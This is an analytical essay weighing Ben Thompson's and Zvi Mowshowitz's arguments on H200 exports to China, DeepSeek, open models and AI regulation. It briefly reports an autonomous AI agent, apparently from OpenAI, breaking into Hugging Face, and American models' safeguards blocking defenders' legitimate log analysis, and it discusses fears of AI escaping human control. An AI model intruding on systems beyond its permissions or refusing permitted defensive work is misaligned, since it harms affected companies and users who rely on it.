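| Training run | $100 million | $150 million | $150 million |
| Inference bill | $10 million | $10 million to $50 million | $20 million to $60 million |

The correction makes the H200 look better value, which strengthens his case against selling it. But the case would be weaker if American labs learned to train with 4-bit numbers instead of the 8-bit numbers assumed in these figures. Using 4-bit numbers is faster but less exact, and Blackwell chips can do it, while Hopper chips such as the H200 cannot. If labs trained this way, the institute estimates that an H200 cluster would deliver a fifth of a B300 cluster's performance per dollar, and the $150 million would become $500 million. It knew of no lab doing this at scale at the end of 2025.

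A rich company or a government that subsidises it can pay a 50% premium, so the number of chips matters more than the price. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) wrote that the real question was whether the United States would sell a few hundred thousand H200-class chips or several million. The Institute for Progress expected the United States to get 21 to 49 times as much of the AI compute produced in 2026 as China if there were no exports or smuggling. Unlimited H200 sales would cut that to between 1.2 and 6.7 times, depending on Chinese demand and the use of 4-bit arithmetic.

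Keeping China on CUDA is hard to reconcile with keeping America far ahead. If Nvidia sells enough to meet most Chinese demand, America loses much of its lead. If it sells much less, America keeps its lead, but Huawei still has as many customers as it can supply. White House officials told Albergotti that the volume would be too low to threaten American cloud companies abroad, yet they expected it to slow Huawei. In *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang* (2026), Mowshowitz found the same contradiction in Huang's argument that the sales would not affect China's access to compute but would decide whether it stayed on CUDA. Thompson is more consistent, because he accepts that China would get the compute.

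### Chips that Americans might have bought

Mowshowitz also objects that, even if the sales do create some dependence, each chip sold to China is one fewer for an American customer, because Nvidia can sell every chip it makes. He cited Thompson, who by Mowshowitz's account had noticed that H20s would sell out if Nvidia offered them elsewhere, yet Nvidia took a writedown of about $5 billion on them.

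The January 2026 export rule addresses this objection by requiring sellers to certify that exports to China will not delay American orders or use factory capacity that would otherwise serve American customers. The Institute for Progress' *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026) tested whether sellers could honestly certify this, and reached different conclusions for old and new chips.

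The public evidence that China was taking chips already in stock from Americans was weak. Nvidia had about 700,000 H200s in late 2025, and recorded sales of H100s and H200s had fallen from 791,000 in the third quarter of 2024 to 23,000 in the last quarter of 2025. American buyers wanted Blackwells. But the price of renting an H200 had risen from about $3.20 an hour to $4.00 in a year, and some customers might have bought the chips at the $27,000 that Nvidia was reportedly asking in China.

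For new chips, there was strong evidence that sales to China would leave America with less computing power. The H200 competes with better chips for TSMC's production lines, packaging and high-bandwidth memory, all of which were in short supply in 2026. An H200 uses six stacks of the same memory that a B200 uses, and a B200 uses eight. If memory is the limit, making 100,000 H200s means making 75,000 fewer B200s. Each B200 is about 2.25 times as fast at 8-bit arithmetic, so America loses about 1.7 units of computing power for every unit that China gains. This is a maximum, because it assumes that memory makers cannot increase production. But Nvidia did have to choose between making chips for China and making better ones for America. It made about 250,000 H200s for China early in the year, and in March, while it waited for Beijing's approval, it reportedly moved capacity to its newer Rubin chips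 for American customers.

Mowshowitz's claim that every exported chip "would have gone to America instead" is too strong for the old stock but roughly right for new production. To the extent that the chips stored in Hong Kong are new, they are a waste, because Americans gave up better chips so that these could be made, and China did not get the compute.

### What China bought

Mowshowitz had said that the H200 decision might do little harm or good if China somehow refused the chips. This is close to what happened. Within days of the announcement, Trivium China (2025) relayed a Financial Times report that regulators were considering making buyers explain why Chinese suppliers could not meet their needs. Sacks then said "They're rejecting our chips", according to Bloomberg's *China Is ‘Rejecting’ H200, Outfoxing US Strategy, Sacks Says* (2025), and seemed unsure his plan to challenge Huawei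 in China would work.

Beijing's caution suggests that it shared some of Thompson's reasoning. If imported chips could not hurt Huawei, Beijing would have had less reason to keep them out. But such rules also prevent sales from working as Thompson argued. A company that can import an H200 only when no Chinese chip will do is not buying it in place of an Ascend, so the import gives China more compute while taking few sales from Huawei.

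Deliveries began in August 2026 with another condition. James (2026) reported in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* that each company's American licence was thought to cover up to 100,000 chips, most of which had to stay outside the mainland. Engineers can still write CUDA code for a chip in Malaysia, so the location rule keeps Chinese companies using Nvidia's software while reserving the mainland market for Huawei.

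In the quarter before it stopped shipping Hopper products to China, Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of them there, equivalent to about 89,000 H200s at $27,000 each. That many H200s would have roughly a third of the arithmetic speed that Colossus, xAI's data centre in Memphis, had in June 2025. Mowshowitz had said that sales of $3.5 billion a quarter, which CNBC had forecast, would be a disaster for national security. Sales in this one quarter were about two-thirds of that. They were too small to change the balance of compute, though the chips were useful to the buyers.

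Those buyers included a university with deep ties to the Chinese military, which bought H200s in October 2026 despite being on an American blacklist, according to AsiaOne's *Military-linked Chinese university bought Nvidia H200 chips despite US blacklist, records show* (2026). In Wang and Delach's survey, the Chinese writers who favoured buying the chips wanted them because China was short of compute, which was also why Mowshowitz opposed selling them.

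### Huawei's chips in use

Huawei's individual chips are respectable. The Institute for Progress says the H200 has about 32% more processing power and 50% more memory bandwidth than Huawei's Ascend 910C, and ECIPE's *NVIDIA in Chinese Market* puts the 910C's inference performance at 60% to 80% of the H100's. Huawei compensates by connecting more chips. Its CloudMatrix system joins 384 of them to compete with an Nvidia system of 72, and *High Stakes in the U.S.-China AI Chip Race* says this approach appears to be working.

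But it needs a lot of chips to do this and cannot make many. Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025), in *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, identified high-bandwidth memory as the bottleneck. The Institute for Progress estimated that China would make only 1% to 2% as much AI computing power as the United States in 2026. The quality gap was also growing. According to ChinaTalk's *AI Hardware Net Assessment*, Nvidia's best chip was about four times as powerful as Huawei's, and would be 26 times as powerful in late 2027 if both companies followed their published plans.

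Mowshowitz was right that American chips would be worth a great deal to China. AsiaOne reported in November 2026 that Chinese companies' demand for computing power was growing, and the Institute for Progress had expected even Huawei's peak production to fall well short of what Chinese buyers wanted.

Thompson's view that Chinese companies could make the Ascend usable has some support. *High Stakes in the U.S.-China AI Chip Race* gives the example of DeepSeek-R1-Safe, a model trained on 1,000 Ascend chips. But the biggest models take tens or hundreds of thousands of the latest chips, according to the Carnegie Endowment, so the example doesn't show whether Huawei's software can work on clusters of that size, where its faults are hardest to fix.

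Thompson's remedy has worked less well. Washington approved H200 sales, but Beijing restricted them because it wanted to depend less on American technology. Thompson could answer that the approval came too late, after years of US restrictions had taught Beijing not to rely on American suppliers. If so, leaving the chips unrestricted in 2022 might have kept China on CUDA, but selling them now probably won't.

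## What does China's progress show about chip controls and safety rules?

On January 27, 2025, Nvidia's shares fell 17%, at the time the largest one-day loss of market value in history. Investors were alarmed by DeepSeek, whose new model R1 did about as well as OpenAI's o1 on problems that need step-by-step reasoning. R1 was also open-weight, so anyone could download its trained parameters and run it. Thompson published his *DeepSeek FAQ* on Stratechery that day, a month before he proposed ending the chip ban. In it he expressed doubts about chip controls and AI safety rules, and Mowshowitz responded to both within two days.

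### What DeepSeek did with weaker chips

DeepSeek used 2,048 H800s to train V3, the model on which it built R1. The H800 was an earlier reduced chip that Nvidia could sell to China until the United States tightened its limits in 2023. It exchanges data with other chips more slowly than the H100, a serious handicap when thousands of chips must keep sharing results to train one model. DeepSeek's engineers set aside 20 of the 132 processing units on each chip to manage this traffic. CUDA does not allow this, so they programmed those units in a low-level language. They also divided the model into "experts", so that each token used only 37 billion of the model's 671 billion parameters.

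DeepSeek said the final training run took about 2.8 million chip-hours, which would cost $5.6 million at $2 per chip-hour. Some Americans thought the company was lying, but Thompson did the arithmetic and found the number plausible. By his figures, the run would have taken about two weeks if the cluster had worked at full theoretical speed. It took a little under two months, which is reasonable because training never runs at full speed.

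Thompson first gave the case for the chip ban. Nobody can embargo know-how, but chips are physical objects, so they matter more as America's lead in software shrinks. He also accepted that DeepSeek would do better with more compute. But he thought the ban had led directly to DeepSeek's innovations, which would help Huawei's chips too. American labs had neglected such methods because they could buy more chips from Nvidia. He already feared that the ban would create competitors to American chip companies. DeepSeek's success also led him to doubt, in his February article, that controls could keep China out of AI at all.

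Mowshowitz thought Thompson's technical account was "very responsible and accurate". In *DeepSeek Panic at the App Store* (2025) he also accepted the $5.6 million figure, but stressed that it left out the staff, the experiments and the cluster itself. He disagreed with Thompson about the implications. He argued that the same methods would work better with more compute, which American labs had, and that those labs could now copy them. In *DeepSeek Lemon, It's Wednesday* (2025) he pointed out that DeepSeek's own chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, who had little reason to make American policy look effective, had named access to chips as the company's main limit. In December 2025 Mowshowitz found the same complaint in DeepSeek's paper on its V3.2 model, which he took to mean that more compute would have made the model far more capable.

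DeepSeek also benefited from going second. OpenAI had already shown with o1 that training a model to reason at length worked, and Mowshowitz repeated an estimate from ChinaTalk's coverage that "chasers" need a tenth of the compute that pioneers do. Thompson also thought it would be odd if DeepSeek had not distilled American models, that is, sent questions to these stronger models and trained its own on the answers. R1 is therefore good evidence that a lab with restricted chips can catch up with an existing model, but much weaker evidence that it could have got there first.

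Building a good model also takes far less compute than serving it to billions of people, as the Carnegie Endowment (2025) noted that January. DeepSeek soon limited new registrations to people with Chinese phone numbers, and its service slowed. Moonshot, another Chinese company, likewise paused new subscriptions in July 2026 after releasing Kimi K3. But Anthropic was also short of compute that summer, so a waiting list is weak evidence about the effect of export controls.

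Mowshowitz was wrong about the politics. He did not expect Washington to drop the controls in response to DeepSeek, and he was certain that being impressed by China's engineers would not lead Trump to sell the country chips. Trump approved H200 sales to China before the end of the year, though for other reasons.

### Releasing a model and building one

Thompson's FAQ treats chip controls and safety regulation as versions of the same mistake, trying to keep America ahead by restricting others. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI required developers of the largest models to report their safety tests to the government, and Thompson called it OpenAI's "greatest crime". He thought OpenAI and others in San Francisco had spread alarm in Washington, and that the resulting rules would protect the companies already in front. He recalled that OpenAI had withheld its GPT-2 model in 2019 as too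 dangerous to release, and six years later anyone could download something far better. He wrote that America should "stop campaigning for regulations" and that its companies should drop everything that did not help them win. He said he understood the fear that AI could end in disaster, but "there is no stopping this train", and he preferred many AIs to "an unaccountable board ruling all of us".

Thompson had been milder about Biden's diffusion rule of January 2025, which would have controlled sales of AI chips to most of the world. According to the public summary of a subscriber-only Stratechery update, he thought the motivation made sense but worried about the precedent and second-order effects.

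In February he turned the point about GPT-2 into a general test. He wrote that DeepSeek's models set the "minimum open capability", and that a developer whose model was no better had no real excuse to keep it closed. He called safety objections "moot" because anyone who wanted to misuse such a model could use DeepSeek's.

This is a reasonable argument about *releasing* models, provided that the two are equal in the abilities that could do harm. It doesn't apply to a model that is better than every open one. It also doesn't count against rules on *developing* models, such as requirements to test them, guard their parameters against theft or keep experimental agents from getting loose. A government could let companies publish any model at DeepSeek's level and still regulate OpenAI's and Google's work on the most capable models.

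Thompson also opposes rules on development, for different reasons. When Dario Amodei proposed in September 2026 that the leading labs slow down, Thompson called the idea unrealistic and aimed mostly at political control of AI, according to another summary on Stratechery.

Mowshowitz read the FAQ as a call for no regulation and no safety work beyond what profit requires, which is slightly stronger than what Thompson wrote. His main objection was that Thompson worries about the wrong people controlling AI, when humans might lose control altogether. If AIs more capable than people could take power from people, creating as many of these AIs as possible and giving up collective control over them would make that more likely. Thompson's proposal of "more AIs" helps prevent a monopoly but not the loss of control Mowshowitz fears. The FAQ's only answer to that fear is that nobody can stop AI anyway.

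Mowshowitz also defended the thresholds in some proposed safety rules, which apply only to models trained with more than a given amount of compute. DeepSeek's efficiency seemed to make such thresholds pointless, but he thought they still made sense because anyone who applied DeepSeek's methods with more compute would get a stronger model. He argued that governments could restrict a model even after its public release. If hosting it became illegal, determined people would keep their copies, but most companies, researchers and data-centre operators would stop using it. He did not want R1 restricted, and he admitted that a ban would do little against a model that was dangerous even in a few people's hands.

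He also doubted that China would keep letting its labs publish their best work. Because models that anyone can run are hard to censor, he guessed that the Communist Party would have to choose between its AI industry and its control of information in less than two years. Those two years are nearly over. Alibaba stopped releasing its leading models' weights early in 2026 but changed course in July, around the time of a speech in which Xi encouraged open source. Thompson argues that open models serve China's interests because cheap AI makes robots and other physical goods, which China is good at making, more valuable, and because free models weaken the American labs. Events so far support Thompson on this point, and American rules on release cannot by themselves keep capable open models out of circulation.

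Thompson applied the argument to cybersecurity in Stratechery's *Who's Afraid of Chinese Models?* (2026). That July, an autonomous AI agent had broken into Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. The company's security team asked leading American models to help analyse the attack, but the models' safeguards could not distinguish defenders from attackers and blocked the requests. The team instead used GLM 5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, to go through more than 17,000 log entries. Thompson blamed directives from the Trump administration and wanted it to loosen the limits on Anthropic's Fable and OpenAI's Sol. The case supports him, since the safeguards kept an American company from using the best American models to defend itself.

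Two days later, on July 22, Thompson published an update saying that OpenAI had hacked Hugging Face by accident. In his summary on Stratechery, he called the lessons "more encouraging than people realize". The break-in is also a good argument for rules on development. Better tools for defenders might have limited the damage, but because the break-in came from inside a leading American lab, only stricter containment at OpenAI would have prevented it.

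Thompson also proposed a law to help American developers of open models. It would declare that collecting data to train models is fair use, and would stop AI companies from banning distillation in their terms of service, at least for American customers. American developers obey those bans but Chinese developers do not, so the Americans end up learning from Chinese models that learned from American ones. By contrast, Mowshowitz had suggested in January 2025, half joking, that labs which realised they were "just feeding capability to the Chinese" could keep their best models for internal use. Thompson's law would probably shorten the frontier labs' lead over everyone. Thompson accepts this because he expects the labs to do well anyway.

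### Does Thompson believe in AGI?

Mowshowitz explained all this in *AI #129* by saying that Thompson does not believe in AGI. That misdescribes what Thompson wrote in early 2025. In the FAQ, Thompson answered the question of whether we are close to AGI with "It definitely seems like it." He also wrote that AIs had begun to teach themselves and one another, and called this "the assembly of an AI takeoff scenario in realtime". Mowshowitz had quoted the first passage himself, two days after the FAQ came out. Thompson's fear of a Chinese attack on TSMC also depends on AI becoming powerful enough to decide a war.

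Thompson's 2026 writing fits the diagnosis better. *Who's Afraid of Chinese Models?* does not mention AGI. It compares intelligence to oil and copper, which sell at one price whoever produces them, so the producer with the lowest costs makes the most money. Thompson expects Anthropic and OpenAI to have the lowest costs, because they reach each level of ability months before their competitors and spend those months making it cheaper to provide. He treats this lead as a commercial advantage. Hacking is the only danger from Chinese models that he takes seriously.

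Thompson seems to expect very capable AI and to think of it as a product that many companies will sell. Mowshowitz expects it to do AI research, design weapons and chips, and possibly escape human control. Two people who agree that AGI will arrive in 2028 could still disagree in this way, so whether Thompson "believes in AGI" matters less than what he expects to happen after it arrives. He has published less about that.

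### Two years or fifteen

The date still matters a lot for chip policy, because export controls protect a temporary lead. Suppose that under strict controls China needs eight years to make enough good chips of its own. Suppose also, in Thompson's favour, that China would work less hard at this and need twelve years if it could buy from Nvidia. Transformative AI, meaning AI that changes economies and armies as much as the industrial revolution did, could arrive at any point.

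| Transformative AI arrives in | With strict controls | With sales |
|---|---|---|
| 2 years | America has far more compute | China has bought much of what it lacked |
| 10 years | China has its own good chips | China still needs American chips |
| 15 years | China has its own good chips | China has its own good chips |

Controls are clearly better if the date is two years away. If it is fifteen years away, controls will have produced no lasting benefit by then, and Nvidia will have lost a decade of revenue from China. Sales have a strategic advantage only if the date falls between those two, and only if Washington recognises when to stop selling and does so in time. Mowshowitz would reject the twelve-year figure, since he thinks China will build chips as fast as it can whatever America sells. If sales don't delay China's chipmaking, they have no strategic advantage at any date.

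Mowshowitz addressed timing directly in April 2026, when he went through Huang's interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. Sriram Krishnan had remarked that people's reactions to the interview depended on whether they expected the leading labs to reach AGI soon, and Mowshowitz agreed that this was a major factor. He found Huang's case for selling "completely unconvincing" if AGI was plausible within about ten years. He thought someone who expected it later should be more receptive, but should still say no. In his view, Huang's arguments were strong only for someone who also believed that it hardly mattered who had the compute or whose models people used, and he suggested that such a person should bet against Nvidia's shares.

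He gave several reasons for refusing to sell China the chips even if AI stays an ordinary technology. One was that the sales would leave American buyers short of chips. Another was that compute makes an economy more productive, and Chinese companies would use some of it to design better chips. He also expected Beijing to block any sales that threatened Huawei.

These reasons are weaker than he suggests. By his own account, the first holds only until Nvidia can meet demand. The second applies to almost any useful machine that America exports, and normally the buyer's payment is reason enough to sell. To show that selling is unwise in a world without AGI, he would need to compare what China gains with what America earns, but he doesn't attempt this beyond calling the money "chump change" in December. Transformer, an AI policy publication that supports the controls, was more cautious in August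 2025. It accepted that the controls might not make much sense if transformative AI was far off, because the economic case for them is weak. It based its argument on the catastrophe that could follow if transformative AI was near.

Mowshowitz has a better argument about hacking, which does not depend on AGI. Patel had asked Huang what would have happened if a Chinese company had been first to build Mythos, an Anthropic model with unusual skill at finding flaws in software. Because Anthropic had it first, it could let defenders use it before attackers had anything similar. Huang replied that Mythos had needed only a "fairly mundane" amount of computing, which China had in abundance, and proposed talks with Chinese researchers about what not to use AI for. Mowshowitz favoured such talks but did not see how anyone could enforce a promise not to hack, especially when Chinese labs publish their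 models and North Korea can download them. Peter Wildeford, whom he quotes, added that the amount of compute China has determines whether it can run a thousand hacking agents or a million. Compute would still limit the number of agents if both countries had the same model.

### A gap of three months

Sebastian Raschka, in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), calculated from benchmark scores that Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was about three months behind the best closed models available to the public. In January 2025, DeepSeek's R1 had matched OpenAI's o1 about four months after o1's preview release, so nearly two years of controls had not visibly widened the gap. Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation and Mowshowitz had both overestimated the controls' effect on the models. Hammond, whom Mowshowitz quoted approvingly at the time, had expected the controls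 to start widening the gap in 2025 and 2026, and Mowshowitz himself had warned that DeepSeek risked "falling rather far behind".

This does not show that the controls failed, because a gap in months partly measures how fast the follower can copy. Thompson wrote in July that distillation had become more valuable over the previous year because more of a model's ability now came from practising tasks and getting rewards for success. Those tasks are expensive to set up, but a Chinese lab could instead train its model to imitate an American one. He did not think this explained all of China's success. Still, a lab that learns this way can stay three months behind a leader that is speeding up and yet be unable to overtake it.

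China also always had some American chips. Chinese companies bought some legally and rented others abroad, and smugglers brought in more. Mowshowitz noted that on the day Trump approved H200 sales, the Justice Department announced a guilty plea in a case about smuggling H100s and H200s to China. Unless Moonshot discloses which chips it used, outsiders can't tell how much of Kimi's quality is due to Chinese hardware, efficient methods or leaks in the controls. In *Scoring the Jensen-Dwarkesh debate*, the economist Noah Smith (2026) still judged that the controls were holding Chinese AI back. The evidence for that is mainly China's shortage of compute, which benchmark scores do not measure.

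Models with similar scores can also use different amounts of compute per answer. Thompson noted that Kimi K3 cost $15 per million tokens of output and Sol $30, but that Kimi reportedly used significantly more tokens. If it uses twice as many, its output costs as much as Sol's. Needing more compute per answer is a handicap for a country short of chips, even when the answers are equally good. Raschka's comparison also leaves out the stronger models that American labs have not released.

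The gap is wider in hacking. Epoch AI, a research group, put it at six to seven months in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026). Kimi K3.1 Pro came out a week later and may have narrowed it. The two estimates suggest a problem with Thompson's test for releasing models. An American model that only matches the best open one on average could be months ahead of it at breaking into computers, so publishing it would give attackers new abilities. The test would have to compare the models on each dangerous ability separately.

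The value of a three-month lead depends on how much AI progress happens in those months. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026), from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, sharply shortened the group's estimates. Everyone who wrote it now thinks that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. Their main evidence is an estimate that AI is already speeding up research at one lab, which is weak support for a specific date. But if they are right, the first row of the table applies. If automated research made progress four times as fast, a three-month lead would be worth as much as a year's lead is now. Copying the best model would not close that lead, because the country with more chips could put more copies to work on the next model.
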